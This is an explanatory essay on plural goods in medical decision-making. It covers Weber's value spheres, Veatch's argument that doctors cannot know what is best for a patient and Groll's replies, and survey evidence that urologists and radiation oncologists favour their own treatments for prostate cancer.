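# Why maximising one measurable good can fail a person: plural goods and trade-offs between health, law, money and religion

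## What is the problem with maximising one good in a person's life?

Maximising a single good means choosing the option that yields the most of one measured thing, such as years of life or money. People and institutions do this constantly, and often it does no harm. If two treatments differ only in how long patients survive, a patient should take the one with the longer survival. The problem arises when the options also differ in other ways that matter to the person, because the option with the most of one good can then provide much less of another. Philosophers, economists and medical ethicists have all studied such conflicts, mostly separately.

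Suppose a 58-year-old woman who owns a small shop has cancer, and her doctor can offer two treatments. The intensive one takes six months at a specialist hospital 400 kilometres from her home, and patients like her live for five years on average afterwards. The milder one takes one morning a fortnight at the local hospital, and the average is four years. The intensive treatment therefore has the longer expected survival (the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). But it would also use up her savings and make her miss a court hearing on the guardianship of her nine-year-old grandson. It would leave her too weak and too poor to go on a pilgrimage she has meant to make for most of her adult life.

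Her doctor recommends the intensive treatment. Her lawyer tells her to put off anything that would keep her out of the courtroom, including treatment, because a judge who never sees her may place the boy with someone else. Her financial adviser wants her to sell the shop while she can still run it, and not to spend the money on the distant hospital or the pilgrimage. Her cleric urges her to go on the pilgrimage soon, while she can still walk, whatever it costs. Real advisers are usually less single-minded, but none of these four has made a mistake within their own field. Each has an objective, a quantity that a person, institution or machine tries to make as large as possible, but none of the four has the objective of making her life go well.

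### What it is for a life to go well

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it, taking everything that is good or bad for them together. In everyday English the word suggests health, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, health may be one constituent of a person's well-being and is not plausibly all that matters to it. The grandson's future matters morally whatever it does for his grandmother, but it is part of her well-being only so far as it makes her own life go better or worse. If she knowingly chooses what is worse for her because it is better for him, she is making a sacrifice, and nobody should count that as a failure of advice.

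Some of the goods in the case are only means, and wealth is the standard example. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts wealth, which is valuable for what it leads to, with well-being, which is what ultimately makes a life go well. An adviser who protects the shop owner's savings is therefore protecting something that matters to her only for what it can buy or the worry it can spare her.

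The doctor's figure, "expected years of survival", is a proxy. A proxy is a measurable substitute for what someone wants, and it usually covers only part of it. The years stand in for health, which is only part of well-being. Some philosophers also hold that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. If they are right, the value of a fifth year depends on what the other four were like.

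What well-being consists in is an old dispute. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, measured both by their duration and intensity. A hedonist would value the shop owner's extra year only for its pleasure minus its pain, and would count six months of harsh treatment against it. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, without their knowing that the experiences weren't real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, which suggests people want to do things, not only to feel as if they had done them. Hedonists have replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy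 warns against treating the machine as a quick refutation.

Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This view suits economists, who can infer desires from choices and put a money value on satisfying them, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. But people want things in anger or in ignorance. In one standard example, a young monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what such a life would be like. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Hawkins (2021), in *Theory without Theories*, replies that nobody knows what an omniscient version of a patient would want, so a clinician cannot use the theory. Hawkins also cites psychological research showing that people predict their own feelings badly in unfamiliar situations,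 and serious illness often leaves a patient with only unfamiliar options. The shop owner's stated desires are good evidence about her well-being, but she could get what she wants and still be worse off.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, typically including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics find it hard to believe that something could be good for a person who will never respond to it in any way, and some list theorists partly accept this by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Hawkins makes the more practical complaint that defenders of such lists rarely say how the items rank against each other, or whether plenty of one can make up for the lack of another. The shop owner has to answer both questions by the end of the month.

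*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against the three-way division and proposes a broader classification, and hedonism could itself be seen as a list theory with one item. For the shop owner, though, the disagreement among these theories matters less than the fact that none of them measures a good life by its length. A hedonist, a desire theorist and a list theorist could each recommend the intensive treatment, but they would first have to find out about the boy, the savings and the pilgrimage.

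Hawkins calls the assumption that what is good for a patient is whatever doctors would normally prescribe in that situation "welfare medicalism". Hawkins thinks that few people defend it openly but many slip into it because it is so often right. The ethicist Robert Veatch went further and argued that doctors are in no position to know what is best for a patient.

### Weber's value spheres and Walzer's spheres of justice

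Health, law, finance and religion are each a sphere of life, an area with its own goods, standards and experts. The idea owes most to the German sociologist Max Weber, who included medicine and law among his examples in the lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917). Doctors assume that they should preserve life and reduce suffering as far as they can, and they will keep a dying man alive even if he begs them to stop. The question of whether his life is still worth living, and when it stops being so, is outside medical science. Legal scholars can work out which rule will achieve a result that someone already wants, but they cannot show by legal reasoning that there should be law at all.

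On this view, experts supply the means to an end that their expertise does not determine. Weber added that they can also tell a person what a chosen end will require them to give up, what side effects to expect, and which of their deeper convictions the choice fits or contradicts, but the person must still choose. He compared this choice to ancient polytheism, in which a Greek sacrificed to Aphrodite on one occasion and to Apollo on another, and could not serve one god without risking offence to another.

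Weber's earlier essay, *Religious Rejections of the World and Their Directions* (1915), explains how the spheres separated and came into conflict. As people organise an area of life more systematically, they make its internal rules explicit, and these rules then conflict with those of other areas. Weber's clearest example is the clash between markets and religions of brotherly love. A religious ethic could regulate the dealings of master and slave because they knew each other. It cannot regulate a modern mortgage, where the lenders and borrowers change and have no personal bond. But religious bodies still need money, so they compromised, and Weber cites the history of the ban on interest as an example.

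Weber's two texts differ on how deep the conflict goes. In the essay he describes the spheres as ideal types, which are deliberately more consistent than things usually are in reality, and he adds that they do not rule out a standpoint from which some higher synthesis would resolve the conflicts. In the lecture he declares the conflict irreconcilable. Anyone who cites Weber for the claim that health and religion share no common measure therefore has to rely on the lecture, where he illustrates the claim more than he argues for it.

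The American political theorist Michael Walzer used the idea of spheres differently in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), a book about how a society should distribute goods. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Walzer starts from the view that a society's shared understandings attach a separate principle of fairness to each kind of good. Medical care, for instance, should go to those who need it. Inequality within a sphere need not be a problem. If one citizen wins an office that another wanted, the two are unequal in politics, but this becomes unjust if the office also brings the winner better medical care or better schools for their children. Walzer called this spillover "dominance", and he used "complex equality" to describe a society in which no one's standing in one sphere undercuts their standing in another.

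### When all the spheres belong to one person

Weber and Walzer both wrote about societies, although Weber left the final choice to the individual. A society can keep its spheres roughly apart. The hospital admits patients by need, the court decides by law, and no official has to work out how many operations a fair hearing is worth. This may be too simple even for societies. *The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) uses the examples of medical care and social security to argue that self-governing spheres cannot deliver the equality Walzer wanted, and that citizens have to judge where one sphere ends and the next begins. The shop owner cannot keep her spheres apart at all, because they draw on the same months, the same savings and the same strength. Her choice of treatment therefore settles something in all of them.

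Walzer objected to the dominance of one good because it gives some people power over others. Within a single life there is no second person to lose out, so one good may dominate the rest without anything having gone wrong. A monk who gives up all property for prayer may be living the best life open to him. If the pursuit of survival crowds everything else out of the shop owner's life, the objection has to be that this makes her own life worse, not that it is unjust.

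A person's gains also seem able to make up for their own losses in a way that they cannot make up for a stranger's. In an ordinary trade-off, a person accepts a loss in one good for a gain in another. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that well-being works this way. He held that giving up comfort now for health later feels like a sacrifice, and that there is no overall balance in which the loss is made up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a visit to the dentist feels more like weighing present pain against future pain, and it adds the example of being offered a well-paid job far from family and friends. The reply is convincing in that people plainly do weigh such things, but it leaves open whether there is always a right answer.

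### Three ways a single objective can fail

Suppose the shop owner follows bad advice from her doctor. Critics of narrow objectives often fail to distinguish three possible explanations for why the advice was bad.

The simplest problem is that the measure leaves goods out. The doctor's figure counts years but not the boy or the pilgrimage. Even a well-meaning doctor with excellent data would recommend the intensive treatment, because losses left out of the figure cannot affect the recommendation.

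The doctor may also have counted every good but given some the wrong weight for this person. According to Hawkins, medicine's usual priorities reflect long experience and the preferences of most patients. They may suit most patients very well and still be wrong for a woman whose life would go better with four years and her grandson than with five years alone. In her case the doctor is overweighting survival, giving it more weight in the advice than it has in her well-being. Leaving a good out is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, but the difference matters in the consulting room. If the doctor has considered the hearing and discounted it, the shop owner can argue about the discount, whereas she may not realise there is anything to argue about if the hearing never came up.

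The remaining explanation is that the goods cannot be fully ranked. Perhaps a fifth year of life is neither better nor worse for her than the guardianship and the pilgrimage, nor exactly as good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. If neither treatment is better for her, taking the intensive one did not leave her worse off, and the doctor's only mistake was to call it the best. The complaint that maximising one good left her worse off therefore depends on one of the other two explanations.

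She and the doctor could find out which explanation applies by correcting the advice in stages. They would first add the hearing, the savings and the pilgrimage to the comparison, at the weight most patients would give them. If the recommendation changes, the original measure left out something that mattered. If it does not, they would replace the standard weights with ones that fit her life. If the recommendation then changes, the standard weights were wrong for her. But even after careful correction, they might find that neither treatment is better and that the two are not equal either. More measurement would not help her then, and she would have to choose without a best option.

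## Why might a doctor not know what is best for a patient?

To correct the advice in this way, the shop owner's doctor would have to know how much the guardianship and the pilgrimage matter in her life. The medical ethicist Robert Veatch argued from the early 1970s onwards that doctors do not know such things. That claim is controversial. He also argued that competent patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, which hardly anyone in medical ethics now disputes. Patients would have that right even if their doctors were always correct about what was good for them.

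Veatch's argument grew out of a complaint about how doctors talk. In one of his early examples, a pregnant woman has taken thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects. Her doctor tells her that the odds are against a normal baby and that, speaking as a physician, this is a risk she shouldn't take. The odds are a medical matter, but doctors aren't trained to judge which risks a woman should run to have a child, so the doctor could have given that part of the advice only as a friend or a moral adviser. In a 1973 article, Veatch called this mistake the "generalization of expertise", the assumption that a technical expert in a field is also an expert on the value judgments that come up in it. A reviewer in Health Progress thought this might be Veatch's most significant contribution to medical ethics.

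### Veatch's premises

Veatch later turned the complaint into an argument about what doctors can know. In *Abandoning Informed Consent* (1995) he held that clinicians cannot obtain valid consent, because they cannot guess which treatment will serve a particular patient's best interests. His article "Doctor Does Not Know Best" (2000) gave the reasons, and his book *Patient, Heal Thyself* (2009) applied them to everything from broken arms to hospices. The philosopher Daniel Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, quotes the reasoning at length before arguing that it goes too far. It has four premises:

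1. Being medically well off is different from being well off across all spheres of life.
2. Rational patients usually do not want their medical well-being maximised if that costs them goods in other spheres.
3. Medical training makes doctors experts in the medical sphere and in no other.
4. Even within medicine the goals conflict, and medical training does not teach anyone how a particular patient should balance them.

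Veatch concluded that in almost all cases a doctor cannot claim to know which treatment is best for the patient.

Few people would dispute that medical well-being differs from overall well-being. According to Groll, in *Medicine and Well-Being*, Veatch thought his conclusion held on any theory of well-being. The remark about rational patients is also hard to deny, though it matters only when medical gains require giving up something else.

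According to Veatch, the typical doctor of the mid-twentieth century equated the medical good with preserving life. This was understandable at a time when antibiotics had arrived, researchers were pursuing polio, and doctors were still concentrating on acute illnesses that killed people. Patients wanted to live too, but they also wanted relief from suffering and good health in later years. Then cases like that of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young American woman whose parents went to court in 1975 for permission to switch off her ventilator, made it obvious to lay people that relieving suffering might mean a shorter life. *Value Promotion as a Goal of Medicine* cites the bioethicist Daniel Callahan's list of medicine's goals, which includes both forestalling death and relieving pain. In Callahan's view, none of the goals takes priority in every situation, so a doctor who accepts the whole list still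 has to find out which one should come first for each patient.

Together the premises put doctors in a dilemma. Suppose the shop owner's doctor aims only at her medical good. The doctor can then recommend the intensive treatment, but cannot say that it is best for her, because what is best depends on the boy and the pilgrimage as well. Suppose instead that the doctor aims at her total well-being. The doctor must then judge what a pilgrimage is worth and how much a missed hearing matters, with no training in either. Veatch called this "imperialistic", since doctors are not equipped to promote a patient's spiritual, legal or financial well-being. (He put mental well-being on the same list, to which psychiatrists might object.)

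*Value Promotion as a Goal of Medicine* describes two popular views of what medicine is for. One is that doctors should only heal, and the other is that they should promote the patient's best interests. The bioethicist Leon Kass holds a strict form of the healing view, which rules out everything else, including assisted death.

A doctor cannot avoid this problem by giving a purely medical opinion and leaving the patient to weigh the rest, because medical goals can also conflict with each other. Even if the shop owner had no grandson and no religion, she would have to choose between five years that begin with six months of harsh treatment and four easier years. A doctor cannot tell from oncology alone which is medically better for her.

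### What the argument needs

Veatch made the same point with a more ordinary case. Phil, a university student, had pins removed from his wrist after a fracture, and the surgeon put his arm in a new cast. The surgeon told him that most surgeons would leave the cast on for about seven weeks, but that it could come off in about four if he was careful. Surgeons who prefer seven weeks may agree with this one on all the facts but mind a cast less, or mind having to be careful more. Veatch concluded that no number of weeks is generally correct, and that Phil's values should settle the trade-off because the arm is his.

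A little algebra shows how much the argument assumes. Suppose the cast comes off after *t* weeks, somewhere between four and seven, and Phil has to be careful with the arm from then until the end of week seven. Let *c* be what a week in the cast costs him in well-being, and *k* what a week of being careful costs him, including any worry about another break. His total cost is

*ct* + *k*(7 − *t*) = 7*k* + (*c* − *k*)*t*.

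If he minds the cast more than the care (*c* is larger than *k*), every extra week in the cast makes him worse off, and it should come off at four weeks. If *k* is larger, he should keep it on for seven. The best date to remove a cast can therefore differ between two patients with identical bones and evidence.

Both nuisances in this case can be measured on one scale, so they are not incommensurable, and each patient has a best date unless *c* and *k* happen to be equal. Even a hedonist could accept the calculation and measure *c* and *k* in discomfort. Veatch's argument requires only that the right trade-off differs from person to person and that the doctor does not know which is right for this patient. Incommensurability would weaken his argument. If the two dates were incommensurable for Phil, there would be no best date for the surgeon to be ignorant of or for Phil's values to identify.

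The argument also depends more on differences between people than on conflict between goals. If all patients struck the same balance between suffering and survival, doctors could learn that balance once and apply it to everyone. The argument is therefore strong where people differ a good deal, as they do over how much harsh treatment an extra year of life is worth, and weak where nearly everyone agrees. Veatch did not limit it in this way. Lantos (2010), in *Veatch Hates Hippocrates*, quotes him as saying nobody can presume a clinician is able to "even guess" at a patient's overall best interest. Lantos objects that such a clinician could not presume to know that smoking is bad for people, and that patients would have to explain their values at every decision. The objection is fair, because a doctor who assumes that a patient wants to avoid lung cancer will nearly always be right.

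### Mr Johnson's toe

Groll replies to Veatch with a case from a textbook Veatch co-wrote. Horace Johnson is forty, uses a wheelchair and has had type 2 diabetes for ten years. He misses his clinic appointments and now has wet gangrene in a little toe. His physician, Dr Garcia, concludes that the toe cannot be saved and that Johnson could die without an amputation. A psychiatrist finds Johnson eccentric but sees no evidence of mental illness, so he is competent to decide, and he refuses the operation. Groll argues that what Dr Garcia can claim to know depends on why Johnson refuses.

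Perhaps Mr Johnson thinks that amputation won't save him and that he will recover without it. He and Dr Garcia then both want to get rid of the gangrene and disagree only about how to do it. Medical evidence can settle that disagreement, and here it shows that he is wrong. It could also settle the matter if he believed that a diet of raw vegetables would cure him. Probably nobody has run a trial of vegetables against gangrene, but doctors know enough about vegetables and the human body to rule the cure out.

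Or perhaps the patient expects God to cure him. God is not part of medical theory, so Dr Garcia cannot use physiology to refute him, but his claim may still be testable. If he means that God generally cures people with gangrene like his, Dr Garcia can check whether such people recover without amputation. If they don't, God isn't curing them. But if he means only that God will cure *him*, the deaths of other patients won't persuade him, and the only test left is to wait and see, which helps neither of them. Groll classes this as a disagreement about means that medicine cannot settle.

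Mr Johnson might also accept everything Dr Garcia tells him about gangrene and still prefer dying with ten toes to living with nine, in which case they disagree about ends. Groll points out that no study could show that a longer life without the toe is better. As Weber said of experts generally, researchers can find the means to an end but cannot determine the end itself. For this reason, Groll thinks medicine can never directly settle a disagreement about ends. Such disagreements can be hard to recognise. If a patient with body integrity identity disorder asks a surgeon to remove a healthy leg because it feels foreign to her, both may say they want her to be as healthy as possible, but they mean different things by "healthy".

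Groll's scheme leaves doctors with considerable authority, because many disagreements in a clinic are about means, and a doctor can often claim to know best about those as an expert. This can be true even when the patient's goal is not medical. If a patient wants to play the trumpet again and a well-tested treatment would make that possible, the doctor can say which treatment it is. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* argues that doctors' training in interpreting clinical evidence should lead them to more true beliefs about medical questions. This expertise has limits, however, and *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* observes that many generalists lack the time to assess the evidence themselves. Veatch accepted that doctors are experts on medical means, so he and Groll agree more on this point than it first appears.

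Groll agrees with Veatch that doctors have no special expertise about ends, but he denies that they therefore lack knowledge of them. Dr Garcia knows, as any sensible adult would, that dying to keep a little toe is a bad choice, and she doesn't need her medical training to know it. Veatch's reasoning therefore has a gap, because the premise that doctors are experts in only one sphere shows at most that they do not know *as doctors* what is best overall. Veatch did admit that doctors sometimes know best, and said that they should respect a competent refusal even then. Groll objects that Veatch treated such cases as rare because he confused lacking expertise with lacking knowledge.

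This affects what Dr Garcia may say. According to Veatch, she should help Mr Johnson pursue his own understanding of his interests, however mistaken it is. According to Groll, she can argue with him, or ask a friend or a priest to try. But patients tend to assume that whatever a doctor tells them carries medical authority, so she must make clear when she is no longer speaking as a medical expert.

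Nearly everyone would give up a toe to stay alive, so common knowledge is enough to judge that case, but it doesn't settle whether five years are better for the shop owner than four years with her grandson and her pilgrimage. Groll grants much of this in his later chapter, where he says that patients are often far better placed than clinicians to know which ends are good for them, and that a clinician may first think about a patient minutes before they meet. Even the toe case is less certain on some theories of well-being. On a desire theory, if Mr Johnson would still choose death when fully informed, Dr Garcia may be wrong about what is best for him.

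### What doctors can learn by asking

Doctors can also ask their patients what matters to them. White and Zimbelman made this point in 1998, in a reply to Veatch's attack on informed consent. They argued that he had applied a theoretical impossibility to a practical discipline, and that he was wrong to assume doctors can't learn what they need to know by talking with their patients. They also thought that his remedy, pairing patients with professionals who share their values, was unworkable by his own reasoning.

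Phil's surgeon could have asked him which he would mind more, wearing the cast or having to be careful. An honest answer would have shown whether *c* was larger than *k*, and the surgeon would then have known the best date without expertise in anything but bones. Similarly, the shop owner's doctor does not need a law degree to learn from her that she has a hearing and could lose the boy. It would take longer to find out how much of her remaining life she would give up for him, and she may not know herself until someone asks.

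Some doctors tell patients more than they ask them. *Barriers to Implementing Shared Decision-Making in Postgraduate Medical Education* reports interviews with specialists and residents (doctors still training in a specialty). Both groups saw themselves as the main experts in medical decisions and thought most patients could not fully grasp what their choices implied. Many described steering patients towards the treatment they preferred. One orthopaedic resident admitted that doctors present the story to push the patient their way, and that shared decisions are often more a feeling than a fact. Interviews cannot show how common this is, or whether these doctors give health too much weight. But a doctor who spends the consultation steering will learn little about the patient's trade-offs, and White and Zimbelman's objection depends on the doctor learning them.

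The surgeon Sherwin Nuland criticised Veatch on different grounds in "Autonomy Amuck", his review of the 2009 book for The New Republic. Veatch wanted doctors to explain the options and leave the choice to patients, down to the brand of a drug and whether to take it as a pill or a liquid. Nuland replied that a doctor's main contribution is judgment, which takes years to acquire and can't be given to patients along with the facts. He added that many patients offered a choice insist that the doctor make it.

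Nuland gives two examples of patients whom any doctor would try to dissuade. One is a composer who wants to finish a symphony before starting chemotherapy, although he will probably die as a result of the delay. The other is a woman with peritonitis, a dangerous infection of the lining of the abdomen, who wants to put off surgery for a couple of hours to watch her son wrestle in a championship. The examples are less alike than Nuland suggests. The woman says that it will *only* delay the operation a couple of hours, so she may not understand how far the infection could spread in that time, and a doctor who explained this would be correcting a mistake about how to get what she wants. The composer may understand his position perfectly well. Nuland gives no reason to think that survival matters more to him than the symphony, and clinical experience could not supply one. Nuland does accept an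 oncology nurse's remark that for some people the side effects of a treatment are not worth what they will have afterwards.

The two men also disagreed about hospices, which care for the dying. Veatch thought medical care should be a minor part of what a hospice provides and wanted a larger role for others, including lawyers, artists and accountants. Nuland answered that most people enter a hospice because of pain, breathlessness and similar problems, and that doctors and nurses do most to relieve them. He is surely right about most residents, but one whose pain is under control and whose will needs sorting out may need a lawyer more than a doctor or nurse.

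Even if the weights should come from the patient, a doctor need not grant every request, because a patient's requests can conflict with the patient's own values. *Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* raises the worry that a doctor who uses only the patient's values can no longer distinguish doing the patient good from respecting the patient's wishes. According to the paper, medicine now keeps the two apart by letting doctors' own values into medical judgment, which is what Veatch objected to. But sometimes the patient's values are enough to tell them apart. *Value Promotion as a Goal of Medicine* imagines someone who asks for a tonsillectomy to cure astigmatism, a fault in the focusing of the eye. A doctor who refuses is imposing no values, because the patient wants to see better and the operation would not help.

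Patients are still better placed than doctors to judge how much different goods matter to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports an argument in the tradition of John Stuart Mill that patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than doctors do. Hawkins's point about unfamiliar options in serious illness suggests that patients are not always the best judges.

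### Lawyers and financial advisers

Veatch's premises need only small changes to fit other professions. A lawyer can tell a client that a trial would probably bring more money than a settlement, but legal training does not teach how much delay or publicity the extra money is worth to this client. *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas*, a guide for clinicians, explains that the law treats relationships between professionals and their clients as fiduciary, which means that the professional must act in the client's best interests. Lawyers and financial advisers therefore also face a version of Veatch's dilemma, as they must serve interests that extend across every sphere of life, and no professional is trained in all of them. When the shop owner's lawyer tells her to put off cancer treatment to appear in court, the lawyer is generalising legal expertise just as the doctor in the thalidomide case generalised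 medical expertise.

The dangers are usually smaller in a law office. *Medicine, Illness, and Healing* grants that lawyers, like doctors, know more than the people they advise, but argues that illness is a special threat because it damages a person's ability to cope with anything else. Most legal clients are well enough to argue back or consult someone else. The shop owner lacks this advantage because she is also ill when she consults her lawyer.

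When the argument is applied to financial advisers, its weakest part is the claim about conflicts within the sphere. Money is a means, so once clients have said what it is for, much of what remains is a question about means, on which the adviser can be an expert. Financial results also share a unit, so some trade-offs can be settled by arithmetic, but not all. Suppose the shop owner can sell her shop now for 200,000 euros, or wait a year and have an equal chance of getting 300,000 or 120,000. Waiting has the higher expected price, 210,000. But if she needs 150,000 for the distant hospital and has no other money, waiting also gives her an even chance of being unable to pay, apart from any effect of the delay on her health. Her adviser cannot say which plan is better until she has decided whether she wants the treatment.

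The cleric fits Veatch's premises worst. Many believers think religion determines what everything else is worth, rather than being one sphere among several, so in their view a cleric who advises the shop owner about her whole life is still acting within the role. Whether she should give that advice more weight than her doctor's depends largely on whether she shares the faith.

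## Do specialists give too much weight to their own field?

The shop owner's four advisers each want her to put their own field first. Much of the evidence on whether real specialists do this comes from prostate cancer, because urologists offer surgery and radiation oncologists offer radiation for the same disease. Urologists may favour surgery because they believe, perhaps correctly, that it cures more men than radiation does. Both treatments aim at survival, so this preference does not show that urologists value survival above other goods. They give survival too much weight only if they care more about it, compared with a patient's sex life or job, than the patient does.

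### Surgery or radiation

When prostate cancer has not spread beyond the gland, a man usually has three options. A surgeon can remove the prostate, a radiation oncologist can irradiate it, or his doctors can keep testing him and treat the cancer only if it progresses, an approach called active surveillance. Surgery and radiation can both cause urinary problems and erectile dysfunction. Surveillance avoids these side effects for as long as it lasts, but the man has to live with an untreated cancer.

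In the best-known survey, *Comparison of Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists* (2000), Fowler and colleagues posted a questionnaire to a random sample of American specialists in 1998, and 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists replied. For men with a moderately aggressive tumour and more than ten years to live, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and external radiation equally good. For most types of tumour, each group was more likely than the other to recommend its own treatment, although most radiation oncologists did not claim that radiation was better. Both groups said they gave patients similar estimates of the risk of complications. According to AHRQ's *Urologists and Radiation Oncologists Agree on Some Aspects of Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2000), a press release from the US government agency that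 paid for the survey, randomised trials had not yet shown that either treatment improved outcomes.

Kim, Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Specialty Bias in Treatment Recommendations and Quality of Life*, asked 1,366 specialists what they believed about the treatments as well as what they would recommend, and just over half answered. For one common kind of intermediate tumour, 87.5% of urologists would recommend surgery, against 20.9% of radiation oncologists. Each group also thought its own treatment gave better survival and caused less incontinence. The two groups can't both be right, but their beliefs are enough to explain their advice. If surgery did give a man a longer life with fewer side effects, it would be the better choice whether he cared more about survival or side effects.

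The research that specialists read may feed these beliefs. In a 2025 conference poster, *Assessment of Non-Randomized Comparisons of Radical Prostatectomy vs. Radiation Therapy*, El Kouzi, Kouzy and colleagues sorted 105 papers by the specialty of the lead or senior author. Of the 72 papers led by urologists, 45 favoured surgery. Of the 33 led by radiation oncologists, five favoured surgery, five favoured radiation and the rest favoured neither. Most of the researchers work in radiation oncology themselves, but a large randomised trial, ProtecT, also found the two treatments comparable.

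Doctors may advise real patients differently from the imaginary ones in a questionnaire. Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations*, avoided this problem by using recorded consultations with 108 men who had each seen a urologist and a radiation oncologist at an American university hospital. Urologists recommended surgery to 79% of the men, and radiation oncologists to 57%. Urologists recommended radiation to 31%, and radiation oncologists to 68%. (A doctor could recommend more than one treatment.) The two specialists' advice matched for only 33 men, but partial agreement counted as a mismatch. In the most common mismatch, with 23 cases, the urologist recommended surgery and the radiation oncologist thought surgery and radiation equally suitable. The urologist recommended surgery alone and the radiation oncologist radiation alone in only 14 cases.

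The pattern has changed for men with the least dangerous cancers. In *Specialty Differences in Treatment Recommendations for Low-Risk Prostate Cancer*, Xu, Woo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 225 urologists and 95 radiation oncologists in Michigan and Georgia, about a third of those they approached. The urologists were now more likely than the radiation oncologists to recommend surveillance, especially to patients who had little fear of the cancer progressing. Nearly all the urologists provide surveillance, so they may still be favouring a service they offer. But they were also more likely to think that surgery or radiation would lengthen these patients' lives, and a urologist who believes that and still recommends surveillance is giving weight to something besides survival.

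### Do patients' priorities affect the advice?

Studies that compare the specialist's advice with what the patient cares about would show overweighting more clearly. In *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) followed 257 men at four hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All had cancers for which guidelines at the time allowed either active treatment (surgery or radiation) or surveillance. Before each man saw a urologist, the researchers asked which treatment he thought he would want, how important sex was to him, and how anxious he was about cancer. They then recorded the consultation and checked his medical notes to see which treatment he got.

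The patient's own preference made no detectable difference. Of the 118 men whose urologist recommended active treatment, 97 had it, compared with only two of the 37 whose urologist recommended surveillance. The recommendations depended heavily on the man's age and his Gleason score, a grade for how aggressive a prostate tumour looks under a microscope. Urologists recommended surveillance to about 15% of all the men, but to only two of the 41 who had said they wanted it. They asked about sexual function in two-thirds of the consultations, but asked how much sex mattered to the man in only 12%. Few patients went against the medical pattern for personal reasons. One who did chose surveillance against his urologist's advice because he could "not afford to miss work right now".

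The men stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer, and a diagnosis might have changed their minds. Most of the urologists were also still in training. They may also have thought the medical evidence settled the choice. Guidelines from 2012 did not offer surveillance to men with a Gleason score of 7 and more than ten years to live, and one large trial had found that surgery saved lives compared with watchful waiting. But another trial, with patients more like these, found no survival benefit. If the medical case was close, men who cared a great deal about sex should sometimes have received different advice from men who cared little about it. A urologist who gives both the same advice is applying the same weights to men with different priorities. Scherr and colleagues' results are good evidence that this happened, but we can't tell from them whether the urologists gave survival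 too much weight. A urologist who believed that surgery saved many lives could have given the same advice while valuing survival exactly as the patients did.

Later studies only partly support this. Urology Times' *Study Shows Physician Recommendations Drive Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* reports a follow-up in which only the physician's recommendation predicted active treatment, while three types of patient preference again did not. However, the patients were very satisfied with their decisions, which suggests their doctors may have taken their preferences into account. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* cites another study in which men who wanted surveillance were more likely to have had a doctor recommend it. Either the doctors had listened to those men or the men had adopted their doctors' view.

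To take account of a patient's weights, a doctor has to know them. Tentori, Pighin and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this in northern Italy with 20 patients, ten urologists and ten architects. Each patient rated the importance of eight features of treatment, such as its duration, its discomfort and the risk of permanent erectile dysfunction. The urologist who had already advised him then guessed his ratings, as did an architect who had never met him and knew only his age and diagnosis. Agreement with the patients, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.33 for the urologists and 0.29 for the architects. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the urologists. The patients' weights also varied with how they were asked. On average, they gave curing the cancer 21% of the total weight when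 they rated each feature separately, but 40% when they divided a fixed number of points among the features.

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn collected larger discrepancies in *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (2012). Doctors thought that 96% of breast cancer patients considering chemotherapy would rate living as long as possible a top priority, but only 59% did. In a study of dementia, patients cared less than doctors expected about staying alive with severe mental decline. These are direct signs that doctors overestimate how important survival is to patients. But doctors also overestimated a priority other than survival. They thought that 71% of women with breast cancer rated keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7% did.

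Mulley and his co-authors also explain why such errors tend to persist, with the example of a 78-year-old with heart failure who has a mastectomy for breast cancer. The diagnosis is correct and the operation goes well. She later learns that a friend with breast cancer chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and she wishes she had done the same. If the laboratory had mixed up her biopsy, the hospital would have held an inquiry. But she doesn't tell anyone about her regret, so her surgeon has no reason to advise the next patient differently.

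### What would patients give up for a longer life?

Two studies from the early days of medical decision analysis tried to find out how many people would trade some survival for something else.

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance of being alive after five years than radiation did, but the patient might die during or soon after the operation. The patients were very averse to a risk of immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, they found that radiation was the better choice for several of them.

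The treatment with the shorter expected survival can be the better choice. Suppose an operation kills one patient in ten at once and gives the others five years, while radiation gives everyone 4.2 years. The operation has the longer expected survival, at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years. But many people value the next year more than a year far in the future. If the value of living *t* more years is √*t*, so that each extra year adds less than the one before, the operation is worth 0.9 × √5 ≈ 2.01 and radiation √4.2 ≈ 2.05, which makes radiation slightly better for the patient. This calculation counts only length of life, so even a doctor who cares only about survival can go wrong by maximising the average number of years.

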